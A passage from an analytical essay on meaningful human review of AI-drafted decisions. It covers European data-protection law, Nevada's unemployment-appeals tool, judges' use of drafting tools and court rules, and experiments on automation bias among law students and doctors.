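Kerr had the better answer for Pintarich, who had relied on an official letter and had no reason to suspect that nobody had read it. But the majority's rule could help an applicant who receives a computer-drafted refusal that no official considered, because the applicant could argue that nobody has decided the application yet. This would be hard to prove. The court knew what Celantano had been thinking because he gave evidence that supported his own agency's case, and an applicant could seldom count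 on similar help. Agencies usually control the evidence of what their officials were thinking, so in practice they will find the rule easier to use than the people they deal with.

The majority's test is also easy to meet. It requires only that the official reach a conclusion and express it, so an official who skims a draft and agrees with it may well pass.

Celantano also believed that a senior colleague had to approve any waiver above $75,000, although he had the legal power to grant this one himself. An official who doesn't know he can depart from the usual result is unlikely to do so, however carefully he reads. European law focuses more on problems of this kind.

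### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan or benefit would. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

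Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could try to avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the computer produced. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's national data-protection authorities wrote that an organization cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. They treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data.

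The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her roughly how its scoring worked but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

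The Court of Justice therefore used something close to an adoption rate, the share of outputs that a signer accepts unchanged. In Harris County that rate was ambiguous, because judges might have signed 95 per cent of the prosecutors' findings out of carelessness or because the findings were right. The Court did not have to choose between such explanations, because it was asking which step effectively determined the outcome, and a score can do that even if every bank employee is diligent.

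An AI system that recommends a result and drafts the reasons looks similar to SCHUFA's score if officials nearly always accept its recommendation. The Court's reasoning could plausibly extend to such a system, but not automatically, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. The Court worried that without its ruling the customer could get an explanation from neither, since the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to. An agency that runs its own drafting system can't blame another organization in the same way.

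### What counts as meaningful involvement

An Amsterdam appeal court applied the idea to human reviewers in April 2023. Uber had blocked several drivers whom its software suspected of fraud, and said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained their qualifications and knowledge. Uber had to prove that the review was real, while in Cojocaru the burden fell on the party challenging the judge's review. The difference is reasonable because the company knows who its reviewers are and what they can see. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch data-protection authority added practical factors such as time pressure and the design of the reviewer's screen.

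Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also relaxed the earlier restriction on such decisions, so organizations may now make most significant decisions by machine if they tell the person affected, let them respond and let them obtain a human review. Tighter limits apply where sensitive data such as health records are involved. These provisions took effect in February 2026. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

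The UK Information Commissioner's Office has advised in its AI guidance that reviewers must have real influence over the outcome, including the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should also weigh the recommendation against other information rather than apply it routinely. The regulator put this guidance under review after the Act passed.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches the same problem through system design. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also requires makers to help users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk list covers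 systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits, so an agency has to check the amended timetable before treating them as binding. The Act also exempts some systems that only perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The supplier of a drafting tool might claim this exemption by arguing that an official always signs, but that argument would be weak if the tool also recommends who should win.

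Courts reviewing judges have asked different questions, as a comparison of the four main conditions shows:

| Condition | What an outsider can check in an agency | Closest question in the court cases |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Whether the official needs permission to reject a draft, and knows the rule | Hardly arises, since a judge can always refuse to sign |
| Access to the data | Whether the official sees the whole file or only a summary | Whether Misra's two colleagues had the earlier cases' material |
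| Time | Cases per official per day | Whether two hours was enough in Perlow |
| Competence | Training and experience | Courts assume it |

Appeal courts usually look at one decision after the event and try to infer from the text and the dates whether the judge exercised independent judgment. The European tests mainly concern the reviewer's powers and working conditions. An inspector can apply them to a whole office, before a bad decision harms anyone, and without asking officials what they were thinking. They also cover things the American courts mostly ignored, such as the Harris County judges' lack of law clerks.

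But good conditions do not guarantee that anyone reviews the draft. Judge Newton in Jefferson had full authority, the complete file, legal training and about five weeks, and he still signed an order that discussed a nonexistent affidavit. Poor conditions are more informative, because an official who has to clear a hundred files a day can hardly review them properly, however careful he means to be. An inspector could therefore use working conditions to identify offices where real review is impossible, and then examine individual texts from the others.

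### Nevada's unemployment appeals

A Nevada state agency has bought a system that drafts decisions for officials to sign. People who are refused unemployment benefits in the state can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and writes a decision. Four years after the pandemic began, the state had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic itself, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Carl Stanfield, the employment department's chief information officer, said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that more staff was not necessarily the answer, because referees need specialized knowledge of state and federal law.

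The department turned to Google for an AI tool. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a plan in which the tool uses the hearing transcript and the documents in evidence to recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. At least one referee reviews the recommendation. In a project description published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state chief information officers, Nevada describes the tool as an assistant meant to "augment and amplify" referees' skills, not replace them.

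Officials expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes, according to *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024). For 10,000 appeals, that would cut the total from 30,000 hours to about 830. The estimate was a forecast made before the rollout, not a measured review time, and Gizmodo qualified it with "in some cases."

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the department had been considering the tool since summer 2024, but was delayed by accuracy rates lower than it wanted. By March 2026 the state had spent about $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million and expected to start using the tool "in the coming weeks", according to Carson Now. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as already in use and complains that claimants cannot opt out and might not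 know about it.

The contract sets a 90 per cent success threshold, according to Hoodline's *Nevada Lets Google's Robot Judge Tackle Jobless Appeals Backlog* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. Success could mean the right result or a draft without any errors, which are very different standards. If it means the right result, and referees signed every draft unchanged, up to 1,000 of 10,000 appeals would be wrongly decided. To bring that down to 200, referees would have to catch four out of five wrong drafts, even though nine out of ten drafts they read would be right. The department therefore can't judge the system by a target for the tool alone. It would also need to count how often referees reverse a recommendation, and how often they are right to.

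On paper, Nevada's referees do well on two of the European conditions, since they are specialists and the department has assured the public that they make the final decision. Access to the data should not be a problem either if they can open the transcript. But they may not have enough time, and how much they need depends on who held the hearing. A referee who questioned the witnesses and had already reached a conclusion might check a short draft against that conclusion in five minutes. A colleague who was not there would first have to read the transcript. The transcript of a half-hour hearing would be roughly 4,500 words, which takes 18 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, not counting any exhibits.

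The 1938 *Morgan* decision suggests a further safeguard. Hughes objected that the people who had argued for the government also wrote the findings, and that the agents could not answer those findings in time. Nevada's tool belongs to the department whose refusal is under appeal, though it was not used to argue against anyone. If the department showed claimants the draft before a referee signed it, they could point out a misread date or a missing document. That would take up some of the time the tool saves, but probably much less than a second appeal would.

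## How judges draft with AI and the rules they follow

Most federal judges who answered a recent survey had tried AI at work, but very few said they drafted rulings with it. The survey is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) at Northwestern University. From a list of 1,738 active federal judges, they drew a random sample of 502 across four types of court and emailed each judge a questionnaire in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, about 62 per cent had used at least one of a dozen named AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22 per cent did so daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use.

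Of the 110 judges who answered a question about specific tasks, two used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three used it to edit them. Two ticked "make decisions", which the questionnaire did not define. Because so few judges reported drafting with AI, the true share of federal judges who do so could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 6 per cent. Six per cent of all federal judges would be about 110 people.

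Chance alone could move the 62 per cent figure by about nine points either way, but the 390 judges who did not reply create more uncertainty. If none of them had ever used AI, the share for the whole sample would be 14 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 91 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who are curious about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, and judges who use it may prefer not to say so. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to describe appeal courts.

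The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Fifteen judges said they used some of the named tools but later said they did not use AI in their work. Some judges wrote that they did not know what others in their chambers did with AI. One judge did not use AI but had a spouse who used it and passed on the research. About a third of the judges permitted staff to use AI, a fifth formally banned it and a quarter had no official policy, so staff may well be drafting with AI more often than the judges' answers suggest.

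There is no later survey of comparable quality. Lebovits (2026), a New York trial judge, wrote in *AI and the Courts* in August that use had grown since, but he gave no figure. *Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), draws on interviews with 13 judges in late 2025. The interviewers chose early adopters, so the interviews cannot show how common the practice is. All 13 agreed that judges must remain "the deciders".

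### Learned Hand and other drafting tools

Judges use AI for many small parts of a ruling, such as jury instructions and procedural histories (Bloomberg Law, *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say*, 2026). Some judges also have it draft the ruling itself. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Wu that editing a draft always takes less time than starting from scratch (*Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, 2026).

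The start-up Learned Hand makes a tool specifically for courts. The Michigan Supreme Court adopted it in 2025, and the company told Wu that trial courts in ten states use it. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), the tool can condense hundreds of pages of filings and work from samples of a judge's writing.

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing an AI tool made by Learned Hand, under a contract worth about $314,000. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that six civil judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summarizing motions and helping to draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that California judges can publish before a hearing so that lawyers can argue against them. A court spokesperson said the testing involves only motions that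 judges have already decided, but the contract also allows the tool to be used on live cases. The court would not say whether the parties know about its use. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May 2026.

Riverside County is testing the same tool for $10,000, but staff there use it for research memos rather than tentative rulings. When the company asked which work was most burdensome, the court suggested that in criminal cases it focus on those "with the largest paper records", including death-penalty habeas petitions. Judges in Harris County signed prosecutors' findings almost automatically in death-penalty habeas cases. Help with these cases is attractive because the records are long, but their length also makes a draft hard to check. Riverside has not decided to extend the tool to such cases, and its chief executive said it does not know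 whether it will expand the pilot at all.

### A judge compares an AI draft with his own findings

Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge in the Texas election case, has described his tests in more detail than any of these courts has. As he explains in *Judging AI*, his staff uploaded about a thousand documents to Merlin, including all the trial testimony, the admitted exhibits, the briefs, both sides' proposed findings and his earlier orders. He left out the findings he had already published so that the tool could not copy them.

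He began with just one claim, in which civic groups argued that the Texas law's restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of a mail-in ballot violated their freedom of speech. Merlin produced 1,685 summaries of the material and then wrote an opinion from them. The opinion was mostly irrelevant and also shallow. On whether the groups had standing (a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue), it said that "many" had shown such things as spending money in response to the law. It did not say which groups the canvassing restriction had affected, or how.

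Rodriguez then rewrote his instructions to ask only for findings of fact, because Merlin had no legal database. He named the section of the law, five plaintiffs and the defendants, and told Merlin to cite testimony wherever possible. He called the resulting ten pages impressive. They included accurate, specific examples, such as a teachers' union that had replaced much of its canvassing with texts, letters and phone calls, and a witness who worried that offering someone tea or coffee might count as paying them.

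In the second set of instructions, Rodriguez also told the tool what to find. He asked for examples of the "difficulties and confusion" the restriction had caused, and for conclusions showing how it "has limited" the plaintiffs' speech. He did not ask for evidence that the restriction was clear or had little effect. He acknowledges that he had to build some factual judgments into the request. That was reasonable for a judge who had already decided the claim, but a judge who sent the same request before deciding would receive a one-sided draft, much like the one a winning lawyer writes.

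Some of the old faults also remained. Of the seven examples of curtailed activity that he reprints, three come from groups that were not among the five plaintiffs he had named. In two of those three, the group blames the election law as a whole, not the section in question. He does not comment on this, count the errors in the second draft, or compare that draft line by line with his published findings. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what a judge needs to know before asking for a draft, but much weaker evidence about how accurate the draft will be.

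Rodriguez concluded that the tools he tested could not yet write opinions or substantive orders, but could help a judge who already knew the case. He also pointed out that a lazy judge can copy the winner's brief without any AI. According to Wu, by April 2026 Rodriguez had begun using AI to draft some of his rulings, after deciding the case and in areas of law he knew particularly well.

### What the rules demand of the signer

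Lebovits sums up New York's position: "A judge may delegate drafting, but never judgment." The judge must decide from the record and the law, and must approve everything in the opinion, down to the punctuation. New York's court system requires judges and staff to take training and use only approved tools. Under its ethical recommendations, they should not use AI to investigate facts or add to the evidence, and may not rely on an AI tool to confirm that a cited case exists.

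Drafting is harder to separate from judgment than the sentence suggests. If writing findings tests the decision, as Judge Frank thought, a judge who delegates all the drafting also gives up part of the judging.

New York's rules are also inconsistent, because they let judges draft with AI while the court system has approved hardly any tools that are suitable by its own standard. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that the court system approves tools for their security, not for their suitability for particular tasks. Under its policy, general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal writing and research. Yet the main approved tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, is general-purpose, and the approved list of May 2026 did not include the AI versions of the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw.

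The federal courts have only interim guidance on AI, which they issued internally in July 2025 and never published. According to a letter from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) to Senator Grassley, the guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. It also recommends that users independently verify everything the AI produces, and asks courts to consider defining the permitted tasks. These are suggestions. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying Reuters, says the judiciary's AI task force has made 30 recommendations and may produce more guidance within a year.

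Five judges, including Rodriguez and Scott Schlegel of Louisiana, wrote guidelines with the computer scientist and lawyer Maura Grossman. The guidelines, *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), warn against overreliance and state that judges must keep responsibility for the decision. Schlegel's *AI in Chambers* (2025) turns that advice into a ten-phase routine. The judge reads the briefs and record without AI, then asks for a neutral memo with no conclusions and tests whether the tool has both sides' arguments right. The judge requests a draft only after settling on a position, and gives the tool the result and the reasons. At the end, a person checks every citation and factual statement.

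Schlegel's order of work resembles the Tennessee rule that a judge must state the grounds for a ruling before inviting the winning party to draft it. But under Schlegel's order, nobody outside chambers sees the judge's position at that stage, so neither the parties nor an appeal court can later compare it with the ruling. The order is also one judge's suggestion, which he describes as a starting point.

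In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance makes judges personally responsible for whatever is issued in their names. It allows them to use AI for summaries and administrative work, but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis.

In Georgia, two Fulton County judges made whoever submits a draft responsible for checking its citations. Ellerbe (2026), in *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*, requires lawyers and unrepresented parties who use AI to name the tool and certify, under penalty of perjury, that every citation exists and supports the point. The order covers proposed orders as well as briefs. Emadi (2026) adopted nearly identical terms a month later in a similarly titled order. Under these rules, Deborah Leslie, the prosecutor in *Payne*, would have had to check her citations or risk a perjury charge. But lawyers who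 do not use AI do not have to certify anything.

These orders require the certificate to appear just before the signature block, which is where the judge normally signs a proposed order. A judge who signed the draft unchanged could therefore be signing beneath a lawyer's sworn statement about ChatGPT. Anyone later comparing the draft with the signed order should check whether the certificate is still there, much as reviewers noticed the leftover word "Proposed" in Doyle Hamm's case.

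| Rules | Disclosure | Verification | Permitted drafting | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No general duty stated for judges | Check all output against authoritative sources | Yes, with approved tools | Copilot logs and keeps prompts |
| Federal interim guidance | Consider whether and to whom | Independently verify all output | Courts should consider defining tasks | None described in the letter |
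| Schlegel's routine | Not covered | Human check of citations and record | Only after the judge takes a position | Log of AI errors; library of prompts |
| England and Wales | No general duty to describe preparatory work | Judge must check accuracy | Summaries and administrative work; legal analysis not recommended | No special record |
| Fulton County orders | Lawyers and parties must name the tool | Every citation, under penalty of perjury | Any use, if certified | Certificate in the document |

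Verification is the most common requirement in the rules, but they include little about how well it works. Williams argues that courts require careful review because they lack evidence on how often the tools fail and how often people notice. He also distinguishes errors that are visible in a text, such as an invented case, from omissions. A reviewer can look up every citation in a draft and still miss the controlling case it left out, because nothing in the text points to it. The reviewer has to redo some of the research to find it.

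These rules and routines are weakest on record-keeping. Lebovits says the best evidence of AI use comes from the drafting process, such as prompt logs, draft histories and clerks' emails. New York's Copilot prompts can be audited, but this does not give the losing party access to them. Neither New York's recommendations nor Schlegel's routine includes keeping the first AI draft in the case file, which a reviewer would need to see what the judge changed. Schlegel and Lebovits advise judges to edit AI text until it matches their earlier writing. That may produce a better opinion, but it removes one of the few clues that the judge did not write it.

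### Should judges tell the parties?

The main argument for disclosure is that parties cannot contest a draft they do not know about. In Bright, the plaintiff had no chance to point out that the defence's draft relied on a statute nobody had argued. A party whose judge uses AI without saying so is in a similar position, and will not think to ask for the prompt logs. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when AI wrote the entire document, so on a literal reading a judge who rewrites one paragraph of an AI draft need not disclose that AI was used.

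Lebovits opposes a blanket duty for lawyers to disclose AI use in their filings. He argues that a lawyer's signature already certifies the contents, and that ordinary software now includes so much AI that people may not know they have used it. A court would also have to decide whether spell-checkers count and how to treat accidental non-disclosure. The practical objections apply to judges too, but the argument about signatures is less convincing for them. An opponent can read a lawyer's brief and attack it before the judge rules, but nobody has that opportunity with a ruling the judge has already signed.

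Disclosure could also give every losing party an easy complaint, even if the judge had used AI only to shorten sentences. It would not show that the judge had thought about the case, a point Chief Justice McLachlin made about acknowledging copied submissions. If every ruling carried the same sentence about AI, readers would learn as little from it as from Secretary Wallace's statement that he had carefully considered the entire record.

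A better approach is to show the parties the text before it becomes final, as California judges do with tentative rulings. The lawyers can then challenge a missing argument or a misread exhibit, regardless of who wrote the draft. Telling them that AI wrote the reasons would still help, because they would know to look up every citation, which Payne's lawyer had not done. A short notice on the tentative ruling would be enough, and judges could include it only when AI drafted findings or reasons, not when they used a spell-checker.

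### How far is an AI tool like a law clerk?

Opponents of disclosure have a strong precedent, because law clerks have long drafted opinions without judges telling the parties which passages the clerks wrote. Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, told LAist that every judge and staff attorney should have "their own AI clerk". The Los Angeles court says it evaluates the tool by the standards it applies to clerks and research attorneys.

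The comparison between law clerks and AI holds for responsibility, because clerks make mistakes and judges must answer for what they sign, whoever drafted it. It also holds, up to a point, for loyalty, since neither a clerk nor a court's own AI tool drafts on behalf of a client. If a judge may sign a clerk's prose without saying so, signing AI-drafted prose cannot be improper merely because the judge did not write it.

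Judges' use of AI fits less well with the rules on outside advice. New York lets judges consult court staff whose job is to help them decide cases. A judge may also consult a disinterested legal expert, but must tell the parties and let them respond. Lebovits thinks an AI tool does not naturally fit either category, and concludes that it may help with research and drafting if the judge validates the results. Arguably, a judge who asks a commercial product how the law applies is also getting advice from outside the court and should tell the parties, as with an expert. The existing rules do not settle this, but the exception for court staff does not clearly cover AI.

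Over a year, a judge also learns what a clerk tends to miss, and the clerk can say which parts of a draft felt uncertain. An AI company can change its model without the judge noticing any difference in the prose. However, a clerk's memory is poor evidence years later. In Jefferson, a complete prompt log would have been more useful than the clerk's testimony.

A fault in a widely used product can also affect many courts at once, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a rule affects one judge's cases. Lebovits reports that the whole federal judiciary and judges in 47 states have access to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which is also sold to lawyers. The winning lawyer may therefore write the proposed order with the same product the judge uses to check it, and both may miss the same case.

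Finally, a judge with two clerks receives only as many drafts as two people can write, and has some time to read each one. In Rodriguez's test, his clerks and interns took more than an hour to summarize 25 pages of testimony, while Merlin answered a question about the whole trial record within seconds. With a tool that fast, a judge could have a draft for every pending motion on the same day, but would have no more time to read them.

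## Experiments on people who review drafts and machine advice

An appeal court learns how a judge reviewed a draft only if the losing party appeals and can show that something went wrong. Posner and Saran (2026) add in *Judge AI* that most disputes end without a published opinion, and that published opinions leave out the factual record. An experimenter can instead give the same file to many people, let only some of them use an AI tool, and compare their answers with a correct answer settled in advance. But judges rarely agree to take part in experiments, so much of the evidence comes from students and doctors.

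Williams argues that good review is measured by two rates, how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A judge who signs everything accepts all the correct output but catches none of the mistakes. The Harris County count of adoptions measured neither rate.

### Checking debt cases with cited suggestions

The experiment closest to court work concerns default judgments, which a creditor can win without a trial if the defendant does not respond. In Los Angeles County, defendants respond in 6 per cent of debt collection cases, so court staff are usually the only people who check the creditor's papers. They have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers studied, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

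Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built the Default Assistant to help with this work. It ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. For each requirement, the tool extracts quotations and tables from the case file and confirms that they appear there. It only then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with links to the highlighted pages, and it does not write a judgment.

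The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Each group produced 204 evaluations. Students with the assistant spent an average of 25.9 per cent less time per requirement, and their accuracy rose from about 88 to 94 per cent.

The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. On the charge-off balance, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, assisted students made 62 per cent fewer errors. But an error could mean either accepting a defective case or rejecting a sound one. The rates that Worledge and colleagues report imply these counts:

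| Requirement | Defects present | Defects missed, without and with AI | False alarms, without and with AI | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 3 and 2 | 26 and 9 | 62% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 and 7 | 25 and 9 | 48% |
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 3 and 1 | 42 and 23 | 47% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 and 3 | 22 and 11 | 44% |
| Request no larger than the complaint | 18 | 7 and 1 | 13 and 18 | 5% |
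| Two requirements that every case met | 0 | 0 and 0 | 17 and 7 | 60% and 57% |

The assisted students made 91 errors and the others made 167. Of the 76 errors avoided, 68 were false alarms and only eight were missed defects. A false alarm may force the creditor to amend a filing, while a missed defect can cause an absent debtor to lose part of their wages. So the study is strong evidence that the tool saves time and prevents needless rejections, but weaker evidence that it protects debtors. The figures on missed defects are also fragile, because several students could review the same case and a few cases account for much of the difference.

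The unassisted students still caught about three quarters of the defects, far more than the court had. The students had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and more than twice as much time. A court that wanted fewer wrongful judgments might get a good part of the benefit just by adding a checklist and allowing more time.

The use of students is another limitation. In an earlier experiment that Posner and Saran describe, 31 US federal judges were influenced by how sympathetic a defendant seemed, while students given the same materials were more likely to follow precedent. The researchers concluded that students are poor stand-ins for judges. This limitation is less serious here, because finding a payment date in a file requires little of the discretion that the two groups used differently.

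### When the assistant was wrong

The same figures imply that the assistant gave about 106 wrong recommendations out of 1,428, or 7 per cent. Assisted students caught most of them, but in a few cases on each requirement they accepted a wrong recommendation where unassisted students had reached the right answer. This is the most harmful form of automation bias, because people made mistakes they would probably have avoided without the tool.

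The students also made errors where the recommendation was correct. If they caught more than half of the 106 wrong recommendations, at most 52 remained. Yet they made 91 errors, so at least 39 came from rejecting correct recommendations or from running out of time, since the software marked unanswered requirements as satisfied. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would have made 106 errors, only 15 more than the students, who could check the cited pages. The study did not show that this difference was more than chance.

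Whether human review improves accuracy therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *o* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer mistakenly overturns. Review reduces errors only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *o*

If the students caught half of the wrong recommendations, they must have overturned about 2.9 per cent of the correct ones. Their review would then help only if the assistant were wrong more than about 5.5 per cent of the time. This threshold barely changes if they caught more, because they must then have overturned more correct recommendations too. If the assistant were wrong only 2 per cent of the time, their review would increase the errors from two per hundred to nearly four.

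In practice, as reviewers came to trust a better tool, they would probably overturn fewer of its recommendations but also check less. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that people disproportionately miss rare errors. These figures are a reason to doubt that a rule requiring review will reduce errors by itself, but they don't justify abolishing review, because the law requires a person's independent judgment however accurate the tool is.

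### Why judges may ignore a score and still sign a draft

Other research suggests that judges are fairly resistant to machine advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or offend again. It concludes that these scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Their best evidence is a randomized field trial with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70 per cent of the time, but made errors about reoffending at about the same rate as judges who did not see them. The judges must have been following some of those recommendations only in the sense that they would have made the same decision anyway. The recommendations could still have a small effect on the error rate, because with two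 equal groups and an outcome that occurs in about 30 per cent of cases, chance alone could move the difference between the groups by about four percentage points either way.

Observational studies look somewhat more favourable to the scores. One analysis combined 22 of them and found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence fell over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore think people should worry less about automation bias.

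That is a fair reading of the evidence on scores, but their review excludes tools that generate documents. A busy judge could reasonably override a score yet sign a draft unchanged. Disregarding a score adds no work, since the judge must decide the case and explain the decision anyway, but disregarding a finished draft means writing another one. The draft also gives reasons, so a judge who disagrees has to find what is wrong with them, whereas something the judge saw in court can be enough to outweigh a score.

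Judges also resist some kinds of advice more than others. A 1975 study cited in the review found that judges setting bail claimed to consider many factors but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. That resembles the Harris County judges' habit of signing prosecutors' findings. Trust in the source may matter as much as the form of the advice, and nobody yet knows whether judges will treat an AI drafting tool more like a risk score or a familiar prosecutor.

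### Doctors reviewing AI-written text

Medicine provides better evidence on finished prose, because doctors already edit and approve AI drafts. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply they could edit. Four of the replies contained errors. The physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty replies, or roughly 53 of 80 opportunities, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. With only four planted errors, the rate depends heavily on how noticeable those errors were, so it is not a general miss rate for doctors, let alone for judges.

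Doctors have been less willing to accept drafts in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used AI replies and nearly always edited the ones they used. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a 16-week Dutch-language trial in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the draft in 58 per cent of cases, but kept more than a tenth of its wording in only about a quarter of all messages.

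These results are compatible with the simulation. Drafts in the pilots were longer than the clinicians' own replies and did not reliably save time, so clinicians had good reason to rewrite them. Readers have less reason to rewrite a better draft and fewer chances to notice a mistake in it. Heavy editing is also weak evidence of checking, since a doctor can make a reply warmer without correcting its medical error. The shortened order in *Payne* showed the same problem.

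Doctors do better when the draft describes something they witnessed. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A clinician who was at the appointment can check the note against their own memory as well as what is on the screen. A Nevada referee who held the hearing would have the same advantage.

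Experience may matter too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) audited 50 AI drafts and found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false description, but the least experienced physician left it in. One error and six physicians are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to assign the checking to the most junior person in the office.

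The same audit found six drafts with something missing. When the physicians wrote notes for those patients by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, so many of the omissions were probably unimportant. Important omissions are still hard to catch, as Williams pointed out about legal drafts. The Default Assistant partly avoids this problem by working through a fixed list. If the file contains no sworn statement, the reviewer sees a question about sworn statements with no good answer beside it. A list covers only requirements that somebody thought of in advance, so it suits debt cases much better than findings after a contested trial.

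### Help with sources and help with prose

The students in Worledge's study caught most of the machine's mistakes, but the doctors in Biro's study missed most of the mistakes in the drafts they were given. This may be because the students received short suggestions tied to particular pages and had to answer each question separately, while the doctors received finished text that they could send as it was. But the studies also differ in profession, task and type of error, so comparing them cannot show that the format caused the difference.

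Nielsen and colleagues (2024), cited by Worledge and colleagues, ran a cleaner comparison, in which 206 law students received legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time students took by 30 per cent without a measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Other research that informed the assistant's design found that free-form explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, while explanations that help people check an answer can reduce that tendency.

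This supports giving reviewers links to evidence, provided they open the links. But a citation can make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. A reviewer who confirms that the quotation exists may not check whether another page contradicts it.

The case against fluent drafts relies more on older research on anchoring, a bias that the Singapore court discussed in *DJP*. Thomson Reuters recounts a study in which 167 federal magistrate judges were susceptible to anchoring and to the way a question was framed. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI first draft is an especially seductive anchor because it looks like a lawyer's own work. The argument is plausible, but Martin offers no new data. The classic anchoring experiments mostly tested how a number, such as a suggested sentence or award, pulls an estimate up or down. Researchers would need different experiments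 to measure how a draft directs attention to some issues and away from others.

### Does it help to decide before reading?

If a draft anchors its reader, judges should benefit from reaching a view before they see it. Tennessee's rule that judges state their grounds first rests on this idea. No published experiment seems to have tested the benefit directly by randomly assigning judges or lawyers to decide before or after reading an AI draft of the reasons.

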